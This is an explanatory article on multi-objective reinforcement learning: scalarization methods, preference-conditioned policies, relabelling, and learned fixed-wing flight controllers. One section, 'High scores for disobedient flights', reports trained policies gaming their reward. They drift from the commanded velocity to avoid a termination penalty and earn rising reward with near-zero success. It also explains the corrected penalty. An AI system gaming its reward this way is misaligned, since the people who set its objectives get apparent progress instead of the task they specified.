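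Normalization also makes the meaning of a weight depend on the range of options. Suppose the airline adds a very slow plan D that takes 80 minutes and 2,400 kg of fuel. The time range doubles to 20 minutes and the fuel range grows to 600 kg, so equal weights now correspond to a cost index of 30 instead of 50. A time weight of 0.6, which used to select A, now selects C, even though nobody ever flies D. Likewise, two policies trained with different ranges will respond differently to the same weighting.

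### Minimizing the largest shortfall

*Tchebycheff scalarization* (also spelled Chebyshev) can select B. It starts from an *ideal point*, the best value of each objective taken separately, which here is 60 minutes and 2,500 kg. No plan achieves both. The method measures how far each plan falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and chooses the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

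minimize max( w₁ × time shortfall, w₂ × fuel shortfall ).

With the normalized shortfalls and equal weights, the two kinds of scalarization give different answers:

| Plan | Time shortfall | Fuel shortfall | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Tchebycheff formula now selects B for any time weight between 0.375 and 0.625. The weights also mean something different here. In a weighted sum, they set a rate of exchange between time and fuel, so a large enough saving in fuel can offset any delay. In the Tchebycheff formula, a higher weight on time means the operator tolerates a smaller shortfall in time, regardless of fuel.

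*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates a classical theorem that explains the appeal of the Tchebycheff formula. Every outcome on the Pareto front is the best Tchebycheff choice for some weighting, whatever the shape of the front. The converse is slightly weaker. Because the formula counts only the worst shortfall, the best choice for a given weighting is guaranteed only to be *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective at once. For example, a plan taking 66 minutes and 2,750 kg would dominate B, yet at equal weights the two would tie at 0.3.

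The maximum also has a kink wherever the worst objective changes, which slows down training methods that follow gradients. Lin and colleagues smooth it by replacing the maximum with

μ log( e^(w₁ × time shortfall / μ) + e^(w₂ × fuel shortfall / μ) ),

where μ controls the amount of smoothing. With μ = 0.1, B scores about 0.37 and the other two 0.50, so B still wins. With μ = 1, B scores 0.993 against 0.974 and loses, because heavy smoothing makes the formula behave like a weighted sum. The smooth version also breaks ties like the one above, since an improvement in either objective always lowers the score.

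Someone has to supply the ideal point, and which option is selected depends on it. If the designers of the example had believed that 55 minutes was possible and kept the same scaling, equal weights would select A. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, uses an estimate that it keeps updating, because a learning program doesn't know the true ideal in advance. In its experiments, weighted sums did poorly on concave fronts, and smooth Tchebycheff gave the most robust results when the fronts were highly non-convex.

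A learner may still miss outcomes that are selectable under the theorem. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained a simulated submarine that can collect a small treasure nearby or a larger one farther away. The concave front has ten outcomes. They ran a version of Q-learning once for each of 11 weightings. With weighted sums, the learner found two of the ten outcomes, the nearest treasure and the farthest, which matches the theory. With Tchebycheff, it found only three. The theorem assumes that the whole problem is solved exactly, whereas this learner applied the formula to its estimates one action at a time. In a second task, with three objectives and a front of unknown shape, the learner found more outcomes with weighted sums than with Tchebycheff.

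### When mixing plans makes B unnecessary

An airline that flies the route every day can fly A on half the days and C on the other half, for an average of 65 minutes and 2,750 kg. That beats B on both measures, so anyone who cares only about averages and is allowed to mix loses nothing when a weighted sum never selects B.

This is the main theoretical defence of linear weights, and it applies well beyond three plans. If a policy may choose its actions at random, and the numbers of states and actions are finite, the average returns it can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides and corners. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) starts from this fact. The front of such a shape has no concave parts, so some weighted sum can recover any point on it, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*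 (2026) concludes. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for long-run average costs, that the best policy under a non-linear scoring rule needs to mix at most as many non-random policies as there are objectives, which is two for time and fuel.

Weighted sums are also convenient because the training program can combine the rewards at every step and pass the result to any ordinary single-objective algorithm. The weights can be read as prices, which suits cases where everything at stake has a market price. But people find prices hard to set. Roberson describes an airline that used cost indices of 30 and 45 on two models of Boeing 737, when a careful study put the optimum at 12 for both. Correcting the indices for these and a third aircraft type was projected to save $4 million to $5 million a year and add one to three minutes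 to a typical trip. Airbus reports that some airlines choose the index only to get a particular cruising speed, although it is meant to minimize the cost of the trip.

However, a weighted sum cannot single out a point between the corners. At *k* = 50, A, C and every mixture of them have the same weighted sum, 6,000, so the weighting gives no reason to fly the half-and-half mixture instead of any other. At 49.9 the best choice is C on every flight, and at 50.1 it is A on every flight. An operator who wants an average of 65 minutes therefore cannot ask for it with a cost index. Kubo and colleagues identify both problems, ambiguous targets and sudden switches, and prove that with smooth Tchebycheff weights the best average outcome is unique and varies continuously with the weighting.

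If the airline allows mixing, Tchebycheff weights no longer select B either. The half-and-half mixture has an average shortfall of 0.5 on each objective, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.25, compared with 0.3 for B. B is the right answer only if the airline must pick one plan or cares about each flight separately.

### Many flights or one

Averages suit an airline that spreads its costs over a year, but a passenger with a connection is affected by only one flight. Suppose the connection closes 67 minutes after departure, the operator considers a missed connection as bad as burning an extra 1,000 kg of fuel, and time doesn't otherwise matter. For a single flight, the combined total of fuel and missed-connection penalty is 3,000 kg for A, 2,800 kg for B and 3,500 kg for C.

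Suppose the airline flies A on 30 per cent of days and C on 70 per cent. The average flight takes exactly 67 minutes and burns 2,650 kg. Applying the rule to these averages gives no missed connection and a result of 2,650, which beats B. But the passengers miss their connection on seven flights out of ten. Applying the rule to each flight and then averaging gives 3,350, much worse than B.

If *u* is the scoring rule (the *utility function*) and G is the vector return, the *scalarized expected return* is u(E[G]), the utility of the average, and the *expected scalarized return* is E[u(G)], the average of the utilities. They are equal for every weighted sum, because averaging and adding can happen in either order, but they can differ for Tchebycheff scalarization, deadlines and other non-linear rules. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days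 can make up for late ones, but if the employer fines every late arrival, only the expected scalarized return is appropriate. They also warn against random policies where one bad draw is a disaster, such as a policy with some chance of draining a reservoir above a town.

An operator who flies once should therefore optimize the average utility of individual flights. Most multi-objective methods instead optimize the utility of the average outcome, and Hayes and colleagues explain why optimizing average utility is harder. Bootstrapping adds the current reward to the estimated value of what follows, but the utility of meeting a deadline can't be split into such a sum. With ten minutes left to fly, hurrying is pointless if the aircraft has been airborne for 50 minutes and worthwhile if it has been airborne for 58. The policy needs the elapsed time as an input, because it can't make the right choice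 from position and speed alone.

### Limits and strict priorities

Suppose the aircraft may burn at most 2,900 kg of fuel on this trip and must arrive within 68 minutes. Only B meets both limits, but no cost index selects it. Raising the weight on time leads to A, which burns too much, and raising the weight on fuel leads to C, which arrives too late.

Equal Tchebycheff weights do select B, but only by coincidence. If a headwind adds five minutes and 250 kg to every plan, the same command still selects B, which now takes 71 minutes, uses 3,050 kg, and breaks both limits. A weighting of either kind ranks the available options but doesn't encode the limits of 68 minutes and 2,900 kg.

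*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats limits as separate constraints for this reason. The weighting selects only among policies that satisfy them, so in calm air any weighting would select B. The paper's proof that its weightings reach every safe trade-off relies on allowing all random policies, including the half-and-half mixture of A and C. If the limits apply to averages, this mixture satisfies them with 65 minutes and 2,750 kg, even though every flight breaks a limit, because A always exceeds the fuel limit and C always exceeds the time limit.

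Strict priorities cause a similar difficulty. An operator may want the fastest flight regardless of fuel, with fuel used only to break ties. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, linear weights can't enforce such a ranking. Among A, B and C, any index above 50 selects A, but adding a fourth plan that takes 60.1 minutes and 2,400 kg would raise that threshold to 6,000. A plan only one second slower than A with the same fuel saving would raise it to 36,000. Whatever weight the operator chooses, a slower plan can still be selected if its delay is small enough and its fuel saving large enough.

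## Training one policy for every weighting

The simplest way to offer an operator several trade-offs is to choose some weightings in advance and train an ordinary policy for each. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, did this for urban air mobility, the planned use of small electric aircraft as city transport. They simulated 136 aircraft on fixed routes over South Austin. Each aircraft could only climb, descend or stay level, using five cruising altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. Flying higher reduces noise on the ground, but every extra 500 feet adds about 5 per cent to a trip's energy use, and aircraft that all climb to the same level get in each other's way.

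To examine the tradeoff between separation and noise, they trained ten policies, lowering the weight on separation from 1.0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05 and giving the rest to noise. Each policy trained for 10,000 iterations and then flew 100 test episodes in the same traffic scenario. At the higher separation weights, the aircraft climbed to reduce noise, descended to avoid conflicts and climbed again. At 0.8 and below, they stayed at 3,000 feet even when other aircraft were too close. The tradeoff between noise and energy was harsher, with every improvement in one worsening the other.

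Those ten policies took 100,000 iterations to train and cover one pair of objectives. A grid with the same spacing over all three objectives has 231 weightings and would need 2.3 million iterations. Even that grid would skip the separation weights between 0.85 and 0.8, where the behaviour changes. Separate training also wastes experience, because nearly all of these policies must learn the same things about how traffic moves.

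### Multi-objective PPO, step by step

A preference-conditioned policy shares that experience by training one network on many weightings. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) gives a complete recipe based on proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Flexible Multiple-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Chip Placement* (2022) had already applied a conditioned PPO to the layout of computer chips.

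At the start of an episode, the program draws a weighting *w* at random, with all weightings equally likely, and holds it fixed. The policy π(a | s, w) then flies the aeroplane while the program records each state, action and reward vector.

A critic, V(s, w), predicts the return from each state as a list with one unweighted entry per objective, such as the remaining time and fuel. The critic still needs *w* as an input because the policy flies differently under each weighting, and so will use different amounts of time and fuel from the same position.

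Next, the program computes the *advantage* of each recorded action, which is the return that followed it minus the return the critic predicted. This is also a list. The program divides each entry by σ, a running estimate of how widely that objective's returns vary, and only then applies the weights:

A_w = w₁A₁/σ₁ + w₂A₂/σ₂.

Suppose the policy opened the throttle, and the flight finished 8 seconds sooner than predicted but burned 50 grams more fuel. If σ is 20 seconds for time and 100 grams for fuel, dividing by σ gives scaled advantages of +0.4 and −0.5, which don't depend on the units. Under "time 0.7, fuel 0.3" the combined advantage is 0.28 − 0.15 = +0.13, so training makes opening the throttle more likely in that state. Under "time 0.3, fuel 0.7" it is 0.12 − 0.35 = −0.23, so training makes it less likely.

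Finally, the program updates the policy. If ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA_w, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_w ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising an action's probability more than 20 per cent on the evidence of one batch of flights. It also moves the critic's predictions towards the recorded returns, then draws new weightings and starts again.

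Over many rounds, this procedure maximizes the weighted return averaged over all weightings. The policy can adapt to the weighting only if the networks receive *w* as an input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues remove that input to create a deliberately uncontrollable baseline. Training still scores each flight by its weighting, but without *w* the policy learns a single compromise.

Terekhov and Gulcehre tried several ways of giving the policy the weighting. A *multi-body* network processes the state once per objective and blends the results in proportion to the weights. A *merge* network encodes the state and weighting separately, then multiplies the two encodings entry by entry. A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's parameters, generates the policy's last layer from the weighting. *MO-Playground* (2026) extends this approach to generate the whole policy.

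On a simulated mine cart that collects two ores and burns fuel, the multi-body network covered the most trade-offs. Its hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of outcomes a set of policies dominates, was 133, compared with 98 for the hypernetwork and 84 for the merge network. On a robot arm with four targets, the merge network had the highest average, so no design was best on both tasks. The amount of randomness in the policy mattered at least as much as the choice of network. PPO usually includes a small bonus for random actions to keep the policy exploring, and when this bonus was too low in the mine-cart experiments, all 12 configurations collapsed.

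### What other algorithms change

PPO learns only from recent flights, and from each flight it learns about the weighting used at the time. Off-policy methods store old flights in a replay buffer and can rescore them under other weightings, because the reward vector doesn't depend on *w*.

*Envelope Q-learning* learns a vector of action values, Q(s, a, w), by bootstrapping. When it computes the target for "time 0.7, fuel 0.3", it searches over both next actions and other weightings, and keeps the predicted outcome that scores best at 0.7 and 0.3. A good manoeuvre discovered under 0.6 and 0.4 can therefore raise the target immediately. In Terekhov and Gulcehre's comparison on the mine cart, envelope Q-learning had a higher average weighted return than multi-objective PPO (0.34 against 0.27) but a lower hypervolume (105 against 133). Its performance sometimes collapsed late in training, so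 they reported its best point instead of its last.

*PD-MORL* adds hindsight-style replay, which relabels stored steps with weightings drawn independently of what happened on the flight. It has separate versions for discrete and continuous actions.

*CAPQL* addresses the sudden switches that weighted sums produce, such as the one between plans A and C at a cost index of 50. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which breaks the tie at 50 in favour of a mixture of the two plans and makes the best outcome change continuously with the weighting. The drawback is that the policy acts somewhat more randomly than the weighted sum alone would justify.

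*GPI-LS* chooses which weightings to train on. Suppose training has found only plans A and C, with normalized shortfalls of (0, 1) and (1, 0) in time and fuel. If *w* is the weight on time, A's weighted shortfall is 1 − *w* and C's is *w*. The smaller of the two is largest where they cross, at *w* = 0.5. An undiscovered plan could improve on A and C most at that weight, so GPI-LS trains there. If it finds a plan with shortfalls of (0.3, 0.3), the new crossings are at 0.3 and 0.7, and it moves on to those. To choose between crossings, it estimates the possible gain at each by combining the policies it already has, a technique called generalized policy improvement.

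Careful selection can be slow. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* omitted GPI-LS from its main comparison on simulated robots because no run finished within five days.

### Fuel against time on two axes

Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well one network handles many weightings on a problem with a known solution. The problem is a double integrator, a particle whose acceleration the policy controls directly. The particle starts 90 units from its target. The reward is −1 per step until the particle arrives, minus a penalty proportional to its thrust, which is at most 1 in either direction.

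If only time matters, the particle should use full thrust for half the distance and full braking for the rest. When one unit of thrust gives one unit of acceleration, this takes about 19 units of time and 19 of fuel. If fuel matters too, the particle should thrust briefly, coast, and then brake. Using full thrust for three units of time at each end gets it there in 33 units of time with 6 of fuel.

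Friedman and Fontaine trained one network with DDPG, storing extra copies of each step under randomly drawn weightings. As the weight on time rose, travel time fell and fuel use grew, both close to the theoretical optimum. But the network saved fuel by thrusting more gently, whereas the optimal policy coasts. Thrusting gently to the midpoint and braking gently after it would take about 11 units of fuel to arrive in 33 units of time. With no weight on time, the best plan is to stay put, but the network kept up a small constant thrust that burned fuel and never reached the target.

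They then gave the particle a second axis, four weights (time and fuel for each axis), and a limit of 1 on the total thrust. When they shifted weight from fuel to time on axis 2, the particle arrived sooner on that axis and burned more fuel, as commanded. On axis 1, fuel use stayed flat but travel time rose sharply.

The policy followed the command. Both weights for axis 1 were zero throughout that test, so the score did not reward arriving on that axis, and any thrust used there reduced what was available for axis 2. Because the weights must sum to one, raising one always lowers the total of the others. A weighting therefore cannot express an operator's request for more speed with everything else unchanged. A designer who wants the particle to arrive on both axes under every command should add a reward for arrival that the weights do not affect.

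### Relabelling flights with other weightings

Random relabelling worked for the particle, with two extra copies per step giving the lowest average cost. The program could instead relabel a flight with the weighting it seems to have followed, as hindsight replay does with goals. If the command was "time 0.5, fuel 0.5" but the aeroplane flew fast and burned a lot of fuel, the program could store the flight as an example of "time 0.9, fuel 0.1".

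*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) adds hindsight preference replay to CAPQL. The program stores each step under its original weighting and several nearby ones. For a command of 0.7 and 0.3, a middling setting draws neighbours typically about 0.1 away. When the episode ends, the program also converts the total return into a weighting that gives more weight to objectives with higher returns, and stores the steps under that weighting too, with their reward vectors unchanged.

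The experiment used six simulated robots with two objectives each, trained for 300,000 steps with five repeated runs. Hypervolume rose on five robots and average weighted return on four. On a humanoid trading speed against effort, average weighted return rose from 323 to 1,613. The exception was half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, on which plain CAPQL covered a wider range. The experiment changed both kinds of relabelling together, so it cannot show whether the neighbours or the achieved weightings produced the gains.

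In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested the effect of relabelling with achieved weightings on its own. They trained four algorithms, including CAPQL and GPI-PD (a relative of GPI-LS), on nine simulated tasks for 150,000 steps, with at least 16 runs per combination. Relabelling made 19 of the 36 combinations worse, improved one, and had no clear effect on the rest. In the worst case, performance fell by four times the usual spread between runs.

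Part of the trouble came from the standard formula, which sets negative returns to zero before converting them into weights. Fuel use is always a negative reward, so the relabelled weighting would give fuel no weight, whatever the aircraft did. On four tasks with a reward that was always negative, between 86 and 100 per cent of the relabelled weightings were useless for this reason. Bonin and colleagues corrected the formula before counting the 19 failures, so those failures have another cause.

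The cause is a difference between goals and weightings. An aeroplane that reached heading 60 has shown how to reach it, but one that flew fast for three seconds and crashed has not shown how to fly for someone who cares mostly about time. The recalculated score is still correct, but relabelling keeps replacing the many commanded weightings with the same few achieved ones, so the critic stops learning about the others. Bonin and colleagues call this *preference coverage collapse*. They counted a weighting as abandoned if the policy earned less than 90 per cent of what it would have earned without relabelling. In the harmed combinations, the policy abandoned 69 per cent of weightings on average.

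The critics fitted the relabelled examples better than the originals in 34 of the 36 combinations, so noisy data was not the problem. The damage did not require crashes either, since the simulated swimmer never ends an episode early and was still among the most damaged.

Most of the damage appeared only when nearly all the original weightings were replaced. On a hopping robot, relabelling half the steps had no effect, relabelling three-quarters lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling every step lowered it by 3.5. This may explain much of the conflict with the earlier gains, because Shianifar and colleagues kept the original weightings, added their neighbours and drew between 30 and 70 per cent of each training batch from relabelled steps, which is mostly within the harmless range. It does not explain the results on the humanoid, whose average return grew fivefold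 in one paper and did not change in the other.

Bonin and colleagues' repair is to move each weighting only a quarter of the way towards the achieved one:

w_used = 0.75 w_commanded + 0.25 w_achieved.

A flight commanded at 0.7 and 0.3 that achieved 1 and 0 is stored in the buffer as 0.775 and 0.225. This blend restored 16 of the 19 combinations that relabelling had harmed, cut the share of abandoned weightings from 69 to 6 per cent and increased the benefit in the one combination that relabelling had helped. One previously unaffected combination got worse. The blend is a sensible default for an aircraft developer who wants to use relabelling at all, and the share of abandoned weightings is worth tracking during training.

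### Where to combine the objectives

Multi-objective PPO applies the weights to the advantages. It could instead apply them to the rewards, so that the critic predicts a single number, or clip each objective's update separately and then weight the results.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues for weighting after clipping. In its experiments, combining the advantages before clipping reduced their total size by 60 to 65 per cent, because objectives with opposing advantages cancelled each other. Some of that cancellation is part of any trade-off. In the throttle example, +0.28 and −0.15 should give +0.13, and without clipping or rescaling the sum would be the same in either order. With separate clipping, the time objective stops reinforcing the throttle action once it has become 20 per cent more likely, but the fuel objective can still make it less likely.

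The paper's method, D³PO, also penalizes the policy if two nearby weightings produce action probabilities that differ by too little or too much for the distance between them. On a two-objective humanoid, D³PO's hypervolume was almost twice that of the best rival after the same number of steps. Removing either part of the method left the humanoid with the same behaviour for every weighting.

*One Policy, Many Styles* tested the order more directly, and its results were less clear-cut. Its humanoids had to walk while following five style weights, for energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The reward for walking had a fixed weight that was not part of the command. The experiments used two separately written training systems, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with 1.2 billion steps and three runs per method. In the table, "response" is how steeply an objective's reward rises with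 its own weight, and "leakage" is how much the other objectives change at the same time.

| System | Weights applied to | Hypervolume | Response | Leakage | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions | Clipped updates | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
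| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit | Clipped updates | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, weighting the rewards gave about three times the hypervolume and nearly twice the task reward. In MimicKit it gave the lowest hypervolume, and the task reward hardly depended on the method. Only the leakage result was consistent across both systems, where combining later disturbed the other objectives less. The ProtoMotions policies with low leakage also responded half as strongly, but they leaked less even relative to that response. A designer who needs to change one setting without affecting the others therefore has some reason to combine late. Which method gives the better range and task performance has to be tested on the system in question.

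### A simulated truck

The weights can also act inside the policy network. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, by Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), the policy scores each possible action separately for safety, energy and time, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. It drives a simulated articulated lorry on a three-lane motorway by changing lanes and adjusting its speed and following distance. GPI-LS picks a promising weighting for each of 100 rounds of multi-objective PPO. About half of the training uses that weighting, and the rest uses earlier ones so that the network still performs well on them.

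The three rewards, all in euros, are the driver's wages, the energy bill, and the revenue for arriving minus the cost of any collision. Weighting them equally therefore gives the total financial result, and other weightings can represent places where wages or electricity cost more. On an empty road, the cheapest speed is about 24 metres per second according to a calculation that assumes constant speed, and the learned policies' costs closely matched the calculated ones. Traffic made that speed harder to hold, though the best cost per metre was about the same.

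Pathare and colleagues tested 500 evenly spaced weightings, with five trips each, and included only the weightings without a collision in their Pareto fronts. This filter was necessary because a lorry that crashes early saves on wages and energy and would otherwise look efficient. The results show that many trade-offs are available, but five trips are too few to establish safety, since a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59 per cent chance of completing five without a crash. Safety also depended on a hand-written rule that blocked lane changes when the gaps were too small. Without it, fewer weightings gave collision-free driving.

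### Tuning a real robot after training

The strongest evidence from hardware comes from *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), a system for robots that copy recorded human movements. The policy receives the movement to copy and seven weights, six for matching different aspects of the movement (such as foot position or velocity) and one for smoothness. Training used multi-objective PPO with a new random weighting for each episode and took about five days on one graphics processor.

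Being able to choose the weighting after training is useful on physical robots. With equal weights, a dance that looked fine in simulation made a real two-legged robot jitter. The engineers reduced the jitter without retraining by raising the weight on smoothness. They also got the robot to do a double pirouette, which an earlier controller with fixed weights couldn't do. Finding the weights took about a day of experiments on the robot, whereas a conventional controller would have needed a new training run for each set of weights they tried.

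For the pirouette, the robot needed a high weight on velocity to build up spin, then a high weight on smoothness to come out of it. Each weighting had stayed fixed for the whole episode in training, but the policy still handled the change, at least for this movement.

Alegre and colleagues also trained a second policy to choose the weights moment by moment for a simulated humanoid. This cut the average joint error from 10.0 to 9.6 degrees compared with equal weights. However, an ordinary PPO policy trained only for equal weights learned faster than the flexible policy and still had a higher total reward at the end of the comparison. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap, but an operator who will only use one weighting will do better with a policy trained for it.

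## Commanded flight controllers in simulation and in the air

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop between commands as a walking robot can. Its speed, climb and turn also affect one another, so following one part of a command can interfere with another. *VVC-Gym* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated benchmark built around this difficulty. Each command combines a speed, a climb angle and a heading, and the policy has to achieve all three at the same time.

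### Any speed, climb angle and heading

The benchmark has two versions, which differ in the range of commands:

| Command | Normal version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (metres per second) | 150 to 250 | 100 to 300 |
| Climb angle (degrees) | −10 to 10 | −85 to 85 |
| Heading (degrees) | −30 to 30 | −170 to 170 |

The hard version covers almost every direction in which an aircraft can fly, including near-vertical climbs and dives.

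Ten times a second, the policy receives the command and eight measurements, including the aircraft's attitude, airspeed and altitude. It outputs a roll rate, a load factor (how hard the aircraft should pull) and a throttle setting. A conventional control law then converts the roll rate and load factor into movements of the control surfaces. Gong and colleagues trained policies on the easier version with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards some randomness in the actions. The success rate was 90.4 per cent with the control law and 7.6 per cent when the network moved the surfaces directly.

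A flight succeeds if its velocity stays within tolerance of the commanded velocity for one second before a 40-second time limit. The speed tolerance is 10 metres per second. In the successful flights that Gong and colleagues recorded as demonstrations, the average error was under 7 metres per second in speed and under one degree in climb angle and heading.

Holding a heading for longer was much harder. On the normal version, the success rate fell from 84 per cent when the heading had to be held for a tenth of a second to 66 per cent for one second, 45 per cent for two and 22 per cent for three.

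On the hard version, standard methods rarely succeeded. PPO succeeded on 0.04 per cent of commands, SAC on 1.08 per cent, and SAC with hindsight replay on 8.32 per cent. The published settings give SAC one million steps, or about 28 hours of flight, and PPO 500 million, or about 19 months, so hindsight replay did best with a small fraction of PPO's practice. Simulators are getting fast enough to run long training quickly. *NeuralPlane* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents one that advances a million aircraft by one step in 0.2 seconds. But PPO's result suggests that practice alone doesn't help much if the policy almost never succeeds.

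Demonstrations got training past that point. Gong and colleagues wrote a PID controller, a standard design that reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. It achieved only 20 per cent of the commands in a grid of 50,715, spaced 10 metres per second and 5 degrees apart. A policy that imitated those flights succeeded on 17 per cent, and further training with PPO raised this to 38.31 per cent. Adding a curriculum brought it to about 49 per cent, and the three curricula they tried differed little. The aircraft is a much harder problem than two common benchmarks, a robot arm reaching for a point and a maze, where imitation followed by PPO succeeded 100 and 93 per cent of the time respectively.

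Trained policies can also supply new demonstrations. Gong and colleagues used improved policies over three rounds to cover more of the grid. They also added mirror images of the flights, so each successful left turn also provided a right turn. The ranges in the table show coverage before and after mirroring.

| Demonstrations | Share of grid covered | Success after imitation | Success after imitation and PPO |
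|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 20% | 17.08% | 38.31% |
| First round | 49–53% | 36.54% | 53.83% |
| Second round | 65–69% | 41.79% | 68.47% |
| Third round | 76–79% | 42.77% | 71.68% |

Success rose as coverage widened, but the demonstrations also improved. Their average length fell from 28 seconds to 12, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on more commands from the effect of training on quicker flights. The gains had also shrunk by the third round, which covered about ten per cent more of the grid but raised the success rate by only three percentage points.

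At the end, the best policy failed on more than a quarter of commands. Some of these may be impossible for this aircraft to achieve within 40 seconds. An operator also can't tell from an average over the whole range which commands will fail.

The one-second requirement is a problem for hindsight replay, which takes a velocity the aircraft reached during a failed flight and treats it as the goal. When the aircraft has to hold a velocity, merely passing through it doesn't count as success, so relabelling with it earns no reward. *Goal-Conditioned On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, therefore drops relabelling. Its method, GCPO, starts with demonstrations, estimates from past tests which goals the policy can already achieve, and then selects progressively harder ones. The paper reports that this works on the same velocity task with and without the holding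 requirement.

A planner can also use such a policy for longer manoeuvres by changing the command in flight. Gong and colleagues flew a climbing turn by commanding a policy to turn while level, then accelerate in a straight line, then climb. The policy completed the manoeuvre, but a person had chosen the commands and their order. This is a single example and does not show how often command changes succeed in general.

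### High scores for disobedient flights

In VVC-Gym, the command is both an input to the policy and part of the reward, but some trained policies still ignored the command because of details in the scoring.

At each step, the policy loses an amount of reward that depends on how far the aircraft is from the commanded velocity. For direction alone, the reward is

r = −(e / 180)^b,

where *e* is the error in degrees and *b* is a number that the designer chooses. For any *b*, the reward is 0 on target and −1 in the opposite direction, but *b* determines how it changes in between. With *b* = 4, flights ended about 60 degrees off course, where the loss is only about 0.01 per step. Such a policy has almost nothing left to gain by turning further. With *b* = 0.5, an error of 40 degrees still costs 0.47, and the reward changes faster as the aircraft gets closer. Of the five values that Gong and colleagues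 tried, only 0.5 produced policies with a useful success rate. Larger values gave higher total rewards, simply because the formula was more forgiving.

The penalty for ending a flight early caused a stranger failure. The simulator stops a flight if, for example, the aircraft crashes, keeps rolling, or moves away from the commanded velocity for 20 steps in a row. Without a penalty for being stopped, the controller could avoid losing more points by crashing quickly. In one experiment, the penalty was a flat 1,000 points. A flight that lasts the full 400 steps can lose at most 400 points, so running out of time was always better than being stopped.

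The policies learned to move away from the commanded velocity and stay in the air until time ran out, which was easier to learn than reaching the goal. An aircraft that moves away with interruptions doesn't break the 20-step rule. Total reward rose steadily during training, from about −1,000 to about −300, even though the success rate stayed near zero.

Gong and colleagues' solution is to make the penalty equal to the most that the flight could still have lost:

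penalty = −(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

where *n* is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.995, a crash with 300 steps left costs about 156 points, and one with 10 steps left costs about 10. Crashing is then never better than flying on, but the penalty is no longer large enough to make every risky manoeuvre a bad bet.

### Roll and pitch commands in real wind

VVC-Gym doesn't simulate wind, and Gong and colleagues advise thorough testing before transferring policies trained in it to real aircraft. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) describe studies of learned fixed-wing controllers on real aircraft as sparse, and the earlier real-world successes they cite are in attitude control and landing.

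*Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that took roll, pitch and airspeed as commands. In simulation, it settled at the commanded values in more cases than a PID controller did. The group later flew a policy that took only roll and pitch commands on a real aircraft, as described in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2023). The aircraft was a Skywalker X8, a flying wing that weighed 3.8 kg with its equipment. Its two control surfaces, one on each wing, move together to change the pitch and in opposite directions to make the aircraft roll. The pilot or the standard autopilot controlled the throttle.

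The policy learned entirely in simulation, using SAC and hindsight replay. Every three seconds, the program drew a new roll command between −60 and 60 degrees and a new pitch command between −25 and 20 degrees. Most of the reward was for being within 3 degrees of each command, and a little was for rotating slowly. Because a real aircraft would differ from the model, the program changed the simulated aircraft's properties in every episode and added turbulence, sensor noise and winds of up to 15 metres per second.

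After 10,000 steps, or about three minutes of simulated flight, the policy could fly the real aircraft stably, although it couldn't follow the most aggressive commands. It stopped improving after about 13 minutes of practice. These figures exclude 100 seconds of random control movements that the program recorded beforehand. The difference from the 19 months of PPO practice in VVC-Gym is partly due to the tasks. An aircraft can change its roll angle much faster than its direction of travel, and the X8's commands didn't include near-vertical flight.

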